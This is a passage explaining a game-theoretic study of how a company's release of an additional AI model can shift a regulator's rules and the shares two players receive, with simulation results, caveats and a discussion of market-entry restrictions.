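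In the main example, four models are available, and under the chosen rules Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. To prevent this, the regulator switches to other rules, under which the score is 0.990. Neither player uses the new model, but because the rules changed, Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

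In more than 50,000 simulated games, adding a model often helped one player and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither player used the new model. When the rules stayed the same, the regulator's measure got worse in roughly 40% of cases. New models tended to improve the results when the regulator aimed for efficiency, but often made them worse when it aimed for fairness.

These simulations show that such manipulation is possible, but they don't show that companies do it. The shift in the example is small, and the model assumes that Alice can predict both Bob's choice and the regulator's response. The researchers also added models to see what would happen, so many of the harmful releases may be ones no real company would plan.

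A regulator could stop Alice's trick by keeping the fifth model out of the market, which is the kind of restriction Madmon and Tennenholtz propose. It would have to judge each new model by its effect on the bargaining as well as its safety. It would also have to reject models that could help the weaker side, and companies with models already in the market would have a strong reason to ask it to block their competitors' models.
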